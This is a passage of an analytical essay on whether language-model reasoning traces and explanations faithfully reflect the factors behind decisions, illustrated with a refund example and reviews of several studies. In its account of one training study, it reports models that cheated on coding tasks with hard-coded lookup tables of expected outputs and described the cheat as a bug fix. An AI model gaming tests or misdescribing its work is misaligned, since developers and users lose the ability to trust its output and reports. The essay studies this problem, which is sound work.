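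Eighteen people used the blocks, the timeline and the plain text, using each for a different problem. Their summaries of the model's strategy had a median score of 1.5 out of 2 with either the blocks or the timeline, compared with 1 for plain text. They rated the timeline easier to use than plain text (6 against 4 out of 7) and reported less effort with the blocks. Seventeen of the 18 preferred one of these displays to plain text, although they did not finish significantly faster with them.

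The displays did not help people judge whether the model's answer was correct. With plain text, 17 out of 18 judged accurately, compared with 17 for the blocks and 16 for the timeline. The problems were easy, so there was almost no room for improvement. People were far more accurate with the displays at estimating how much of the trace was checking, but this hardly tests understanding, because the displays showed them the percentage.

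The participants noticed that the traces were repetitive. One said the model had already solved all three problems by the end of the second phase. Noticing this could help a developer who wants shorter reasoning. But Felder and colleagues don't claim that the trace matches the model's internal process. A second model writes the summary of each phase and can introduce errors, although users can check the summaries against the original text.

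### Finding the sentence that mattered

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which earlier sentence in a trace affects a later one. They removed one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write the later sentence again. If its meaning changed, the removed sentence counted as a cause. Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions, each asking which of four earlier sentences was the cause. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even when at least half of them chose the same answer, that answer was right only about 40% of the time.

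One question concerned a man who runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week. The right choice for the earlier sentence that led to "Each sprint is 60 meters" was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that remark, the model began to plan its next step instead of stating the distance. A natural guess would have been the sentence that restated the problem, because it included the 60 metres.

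The example also shows a limit of the test. Removing the remark changed what the model wrote next, but probably not its final answer. The models solved all these problems easily and, as in Basu and Chakraborty's test, could recover a lost detail from the original problem. Levy and colleagues have good evidence that people can't predict how a trace unfolds from sentence to sentence, but someone checking a refund cares more about which sentences affected the decision.

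Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured that effect directly. They stopped a model at each step of its reasoning and let it finish 50 times from there, counting how often it reached its original answer. The importance of a step, which they call its advantage, is

advantage = p(original answer | trace up to and including the step) − p(original answer | trace before the step)

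If the shop's model approves the refund in 60% of runs before the sentence about loyalty and in 90% after it, that sentence has an advantage of 0.3. Du and colleagues called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure it had changed the probability by more than 0.1.

The wording of a sentence in a reasoning trace may reveal little about how much it affects the final answer. While working on a geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and the probability of its final answer did not change. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94% because the model had found a wrong sign.

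Du and colleagues then had language models read the traces and judge how important each step was. Judges without special training did poorly. Training them on other traces helped, but mainly when the final answer was wrong. In wrong responses, 55–60% of the steps that the better trained judges ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential, close to the maximum that the noisy measurements allowed. In right responses, only 8–16% were consequential, although the maximum was about 72%.

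Some of the good result for wrong responses may come from an easy clue, because the consequential step in those responses was often the sentence that gave the final answer. This makes the result less useful for catching errors, since pointing readers to that sentence tells them that the model's answer was wrong but not where its reasoning failed.

These results come from small Qwen3 models, mostly on maths, and the judges were language models, so a human expert might do better. A step with a low advantage can still be necessary. If the model would almost certainly have worked out that day 33 is three days late, writing it down barely changes the probability of approval, even though the decision depends on it. A reader who picks that sentence as important has understood the argument for the refund, but could not tell from the words alone which sentence shifted the model's decision.

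### Checking an answer without knowing how the model reached it

Sarkar argues that nobody should call a model's account of its own output an explanation, and proposes the word "exoplanation", because the account comes from outside the process it is meant to describe. Sarkar thinks even "rationalisation" suggests more self-reflection than the model has done. Sarkar's example of the harm such accounts can do is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had tried to check whether a case was real by asking ChatGPT, which replied that it was and that legal databases contained it.

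The word fits a model's answer to "why?" when the model no longer has its reasoning, but it seems too broad for a trace that helps determine the decision, as in the driving experiments.

Sarkar also makes a counterargument, that a text can help a user check an answer without reporting how the model produced it. Someone who asks a model for a spreadsheet formula needs to know what the formula does, and a description of the model's internal activity wouldn't help. A reader can check a mathematical proof line by line whether or not the model found the answer that way. Sarkar suggests that when users ask for an explanation, the system should say that it can't explain its own behaviour, then offer arguments for and against its answer. Palod's results give this suggestion some tentative support, although that study did not test the disclaimer.

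The reply works less well for the refund. The customer can check against the shop rules that her request was three days late, but nothing she has seen would show whether her loyalty counted.

Knowing what drove a decision matters most when a customer wants to contest a refusal. Suppose the model is biased towards refusing, but its summary gives the lateness of her request as the reason. She proves that the courier delivered her kettle three days later than the record says, so her request was on time. The model may still refuse and give another reason. The summary let her check the dates, but it didn't tell her what caused the refusal, which she needs to know to contest it effectively.

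None of these user studies tested appeals. The shop could test them by sending some refused customers only the decision and others the decision with a summary, then having staff review every case independently. If the summaries help, customers who receive them should get more of the wrong refusals overturned without getting more of the correct ones overturned.

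## Designs that tie the explanation to the decision

An explanation is more useful to a refused customer if the system's design ties it to the decision. Developers can have the model decide from a table of scores, generate the decision and the explanation separately from the same reasoning, or train the model to rely more on its reasoning trace. A company that can do none of these can still test a summary by changing the factor cited in it and running the request again to see whether the decision changes.

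### Deciding from a table of scores

Jansen (2026), in *What If Chain-of-Thought Is Not Enough?*, trains models to replace free-form reasoning with a procedure called Question-Option-Criteria, adapted from a 1991 method for analysing design choices. The model works through these steps:

1. State the question, the options and the criteria for judging them.
2. Give each criterion a weight for its importance.
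3. Score each option on each criterion.
4. Multiply each score by the criterion's weight, and add up the products for each option.
5. Choose the option with the highest total.

In the version Jansen tested, the model then rereads the finished table and writes the user's answer from it. This pass is meant to explain the decision, whereas the other second-pass methods are meant to reconsider it.

To make training examples, Jansen had Qwen3.5-27B work through invented decision problems in this way. Each example had the table in the thinking section, followed by the written answer. Jansen then trained five sizes of Qwen3.5 on the examples and tested them on 100 problems. A judge model, Gemini Flash Lite 3.1, also compared each trained model's answers with those of the untrained model of the same size.

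| Model size | Problems with every calculation correct | Problems where the judge preferred the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 2 of 100 | 98 of 100 |
| 2B | 15 of 100 | 87 of 100 |
| 4B | 65 of 100 | 82 of 100 |
| 9B | 87 of 100 | 79 of 100 |
| 27B | 95 of 100 | 61 of 100 |

Neither column tests whether the explanation is faithful. Correct arithmetic shows that the recommended option has the highest total, but the model could have chosen the scores to suit an option it already favoured. The judge saw only the answers and had no information about what caused them.

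The smallest model's results show that the judge's preference has little to do with the table. That model got the calculations wrong on 98 problems, yet the judge preferred its answers 98 times. Perhaps the small models mostly learned to write like the 27B model that produced their training examples. Jansen could have tested this by training another set of models on the 27B model's ordinary reasoning.

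### A refund that depends on loyalty

Suppose the shop stops giving full refunds after the deadline, so the model has to choose between refusing the kettle request and offering partial credit. It fills in this table, with scores from 1 to 5:

| Criterion | Weight | Refuse | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 5 | 4 × 5 = 20 | 3 × 5 = 15 |
| Loyalty | 3 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| Cost | 2 | 5 × 2 = 10 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
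| Total | | 33 | 35 |

Partial credit wins by two points. Loyalty is the only one of the three criteria whose removal would change the decision. Without it, refusal would win 30 to 23.

Suppose the model rereads the table and writes, "In line with our returns policy, we can offer you partial credit." This is misleading, because the policy counted against the credit and the customer's loyalty outweighed the policy. A new customer who read that summary might expect the same offer and be refused.

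The shop could avoid this by having ordinary software calculate the totals and write an explanation from the rows, such as "Your history with us counted in your favour and outweighed our policy and the cost." The software would also prevent arithmetic errors and guarantee that the decision followed from the table.

But the scores may be rationalised. If the model had given loyalty a weight of 2, refusal would have won 32 to 31. A model that already leaned towards credit could make credit win by writing 3 instead, and nobody reading the table could tell that 3 was the wrong weight. Something outside the table, such as the customer's name, could also have influenced the scores.

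In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) found that the priorities models report often differ from those their choices suggest. They had four models, each with and without thinking, choose between pairs of options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. They then fitted a formula that predicted each model's choices from the differences in ratings, and treated the attribute that contributed most to a predicted choice as its driver.

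The formula predicted 80.4% of new choices. The attribute the models named as most important matched the driver 61.0% of the time. The researchers also asked the models, in a new conversation, to score how decisive each attribute was. The attribute that contributed most according to these scores matched the driver 61.3% of the time, so asking for numbers didn't help. Still, the models' reports were far from random. When the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as packaging symmetry, the models almost never named the replacement.

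Some of the mismatch comes from the formula, which predicted the wrong choice about a fifth of the time. In those cases, a model that gave a reason for its own choice would not match the driver. Where the prediction was right, the models' named attributes may have matched the driver up to 76% of the time (61.0 ÷ 80.4). The models also produced these scores separately from their choices, whereas in Jansen's design the scores come first and can affect the decision. The study gives good reason to distrust a table of scores, but it doesn't show how often Jansen's tables are misleading.

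### Producing the answer and the explanation separately

A model that has its decision in the context can write an explanation to fit it. To prevent this, Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025), in *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, propose a "joint predict-explain" design. The model first writes a reasoning sequence r. The software then makes two separate calls, one with the command "ANSWER" and the other with "EXPLAIN":

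d comes from p(d | x, r, ANSWER)

s comes from p(s | x, r, EXPLAIN)

Neither call receives the other's output, so if the kettle trace didn't settle whether to give a refund, one call might approve it while the other explained a refusal. The shop's software could compare the two outputs and send any mismatch to a member of staff.

The reasoning doesn't have to be readable. In one example about a mortgage application, it is "1,0,0,0,1". The explanation turns the first four digits into sentences about the size of the loan relative to the property's value, and about the applicant's income, age and debts. The last digit is the decision to issue the mortgage.

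The researchers trained five open models to imitate simple classifiers, programs that sort inputs into two classes by a fixed rule, so they knew the correct decision and explanation for every input. One classifier multiplied eight numbers by fixed weights and checked whether the sum was positive. Another followed a tree of seven comparisons, and the third applied an invented mortgage policy to real application data. The researchers trained each model on 2,000 inputs per classifier and tested it on 200 more. Every explanation ended with a decision, which the researchers compared with the answer the model gave separately.

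The ranges in this table cover the five models, all trained on both answers and explanations.

| Classifier | Correct answers without reasoning | With reasoning | Answer and explanation agree without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 47–64% | 89–100% | 47–63% | 96.5–100% |
| Tree of comparisons | 45–52% | 71.5–87.5% | 43.5–50.5% | 99.5–100% |
| Mortgage policy | 81–86.5% | 97–100% | 82–87.5% | 100% |

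The tree of comparisons shows why agreement between the explanation and the answer matters. Without the shared reasoning, the model's answers were no better than guesses, but at least 97.5% of its explanations reached the correct decision because it worked through the comparisons as it wrote them. Users would often have received an explanation that supported a different decision from the one the model gave.

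With the shared reasoning, only 71.5–87.5% of the explanations reached the correct decision, but they almost always made the same errors as the answers. These explanations would be more useful to someone contesting a decision, who needs an explanation that contains the mistake.

Cahlik and colleagues also flipped random digits in one model's reasoning, including the last digit, which gives the final decision. Nearly all the changes carried over to both the answer and the explanation, so both calls used the sequence. But the model could have copied its answer from the last digit, so this doesn't show that the individual comparisons determined the answer. The driving experiments had the same problem. Flipping one comparison while leaving the last digit alone would be a better test.

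An explanation can be unfaithful even when the two calls agree perfectly, since both can repeat a reasoning trace that leaves out loyalty. The training also required correct reasoning and explanations, which the researchers could generate because they had the rule. A shop with an exact rule for refunds could run that rule directly instead of using a model.

### Training the model to decide through its trace

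In the joint design, both calls still include the original input, so the answer can bypass the reasoning. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, measure how much a model does this and change its training to discourage it. They look for three properties, given here in the notation of the kettle example:

- **Sufficiency:** H(d | r) is low. H is entropy, the uncertainty about the decision that remains once the trace is known. If the trace leaves approval at 50%, the entropy is 1 bit. At 99%, it is about 0.08 bits.
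- **Completeness:** I(x; d | r) is close to zero, meaning that once the trace is known, the input gives almost no further information about the decision. At exactly zero, this is the *CASE* condition, p(d | x, r) = p(d | r).
- **Necessity:** changing the trace changes the decision.

The researchers measure sufficiency by having a separate model read the trace and calculate how uncertain the answer remains. They measure the other two properties mainly with gradients, which show how sensitive the answer is to a tiny change in the model's representation of each token. They add up the gradients separately for the prompt and the trace, then divide each sum by the total for all tokens. If the kettle request accounts for 30 units, the trace for 60 and the answer's own tokens for 10, the prompt's share is 30% and the trace's is 60%. They treat a lower share for the prompt and a higher share for the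 trace as signs of faithfulness.

The researchers checked these measures with a hint test. When a hint had changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of traces, compared with 54.3% for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Qwen3-8B also scored as more faithful on the entropy and gradient measures. On a measure based on blocking the answer's access to the trace, the DeepSeek model scored higher, contrary to the hint test.

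This is weak support for the measures that passed, because even a worthless measure has a 50% chance of ranking two models correctly. Summing gradients over tokens may also give higher scores to models that write longer traces, whether or not they rely on those traces more.

The training method is ordinary reinforcement learning with a change only to the step that updates the model's parameters. The researchers tried four versions. The most consistent, CoT Gradient, lets only tokens in the reasoning trace contribute directly to the update. Two others block the direct link from the prompt to the answer, one throughout the update and the other only in the learning signal. The fourth, FACT, disturbs the model's representation of the prompt to make it harder to rely on. With all four, the model can still go directly from the prompt to the answer when it is in use.

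The first experiment used arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary training, a small Gemma model learned to follow the guess but rarely included it in the reasoning trace. All four methods made the guess appear in the trace more often, and CoT Gradient also made the model substantially more accurate when the guess was wrong.

In the second experiment, Gemma models repaired faulty programs and earned rewards for passing a set of visible tests. They learned to cheat by writing programs that looked up the expected outputs in a table. The 4-billion-parameter model's programs passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. With ordinary training, the lookup table almost never appeared in the reasoning trace. CoT Gradient, FACT and one of the blocking methods made the table appear there much more often, but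 the models kept cheating.

The third experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths without hints, then tested it with wrong hints. The models trained with CoT Gradient and with ordinary training followed the hints about equally often. When the CoT Gradient model followed a hint, about 90% of its traces mentioned the hint at least implicitly. Under ordinary training, both implicit and explicit mentions became less common.

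A "mention" can reveal less than the word suggests. In the arithmetic experiment, a trace counted if it contained the number in the hint. A model that follows the hint gives that number as its answer, so a trace that only stated the answer would also count. In a published example from the programming task, the lookup table appeared in the traces but was described as a corrected version of the program. Someone who read the code would notice the cheating, but if a summariser kept only the surrounding sentences, the user would read that the model had fixed the bug.

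Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their methods make shortcuts easier to see but don't always remove them. Similar training might lead the model to include loyalty in the refund trace, but the shop would still have to make sure the customer's summary included it too.

### Changing the named factor and running the decision again

The shop can test the summary "We approved your refund because your request was only three days late" without the trace, by repeating the experiment that deleted the loyalty label but changing the delay instead. It makes a copy of the request that is 25 days late, changing the dates wherever they appear and nothing else. It then runs the original and the copy 100 times each, in a new conversation every time, and compares the difference in approvals with what chance would produce.

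For that comparison, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, use a permutation test. Applied to refunds, the software puts all 200 decisions together, shuffles them, splits them into two groups of 100 and records the difference in approvals. It repeats this thousands of times, then calculates

p = (1 + shuffles with a difference at least as large as the real one) ÷ (1 + all shuffles)

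If approvals fall from 62 to 55, about 39% of shuffles will give a difference at least that large, so the shop has no good evidence that the delay mattered. Almost no shuffles will give a difference as large as a fall from 62 to 30, so in that case the delay clearly affects the decision. Rauba and colleagues designed their version for free text and compare the meanings of the outputs, but for a refund the shop only has to count approvals.

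The same method can reveal a cause that explanations omit. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, a much older model, which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 runs. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited skills, personality and age, but never gender.

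They also found explanations that emphasised the wrong evidence. On one medical question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations always cited the patient's vital signs and never her mental state on arrival. Yet removing her mental state from the question changed the distribution of answers much more than removing her vital signs (0.32 against 0.07 on the researchers' measure).

### What the rerun check misses

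With 100 runs of each version and the usual 5% significance threshold, the check would miss a real fall of ten percentage points about 70% of the time. With 1,000 runs of each, it would rarely miss one. Failing to detect an effect therefore doesn't prove that a factor had none. If many factors are tested, about one in 20 of the irrelevant ones will appear to matter.

The shop also has to check the direction of the change. In the scored refund, policy affected the totals but counted against partial credit. If removing the policy makes credit more likely, a summary that gives policy as the reason for the credit misleads the customer, even though policy did influence the decision.

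Changing one factor may not be enough if the model can infer it from something else. Deleting "long-standing" will have little effect if the record still lists ten years of orders. Matton and colleagues report that their method sometimes fails when factors are related. The shop would have to remove the order history too. It would also have to change the delay and the loyalty together, in case either alone is enough for approval.

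Testing only the factors that summaries name can't reveal an influence that no summary mentions. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) had 12 models choose from lists of five invented hotels, with randomly assigned features and positions. On average, being first in the list was worth about as much as a price cut of $12 a night, but the models didn't mention position in their stated reasons. They also cited brand more often than its tiny effect justified. Testing the stated reasons would have exposed the problem with brand but missed the effect of position. The shop should therefore also vary details that shouldn't matter, such as the order in which its software lists "approve" and "refuse".

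Finally, the check measures how the system usually treats a request, which may differ from what happened in the customer's own case. Suppose the decision depends on loyalty in most runs, but her refusal came from an unusual run in which it depended only on the deadline. A summary citing the deadline would be accurate for her but could still fail the check. To investigate that decision, the shop would need the trace from her run and a way to test changes to it.
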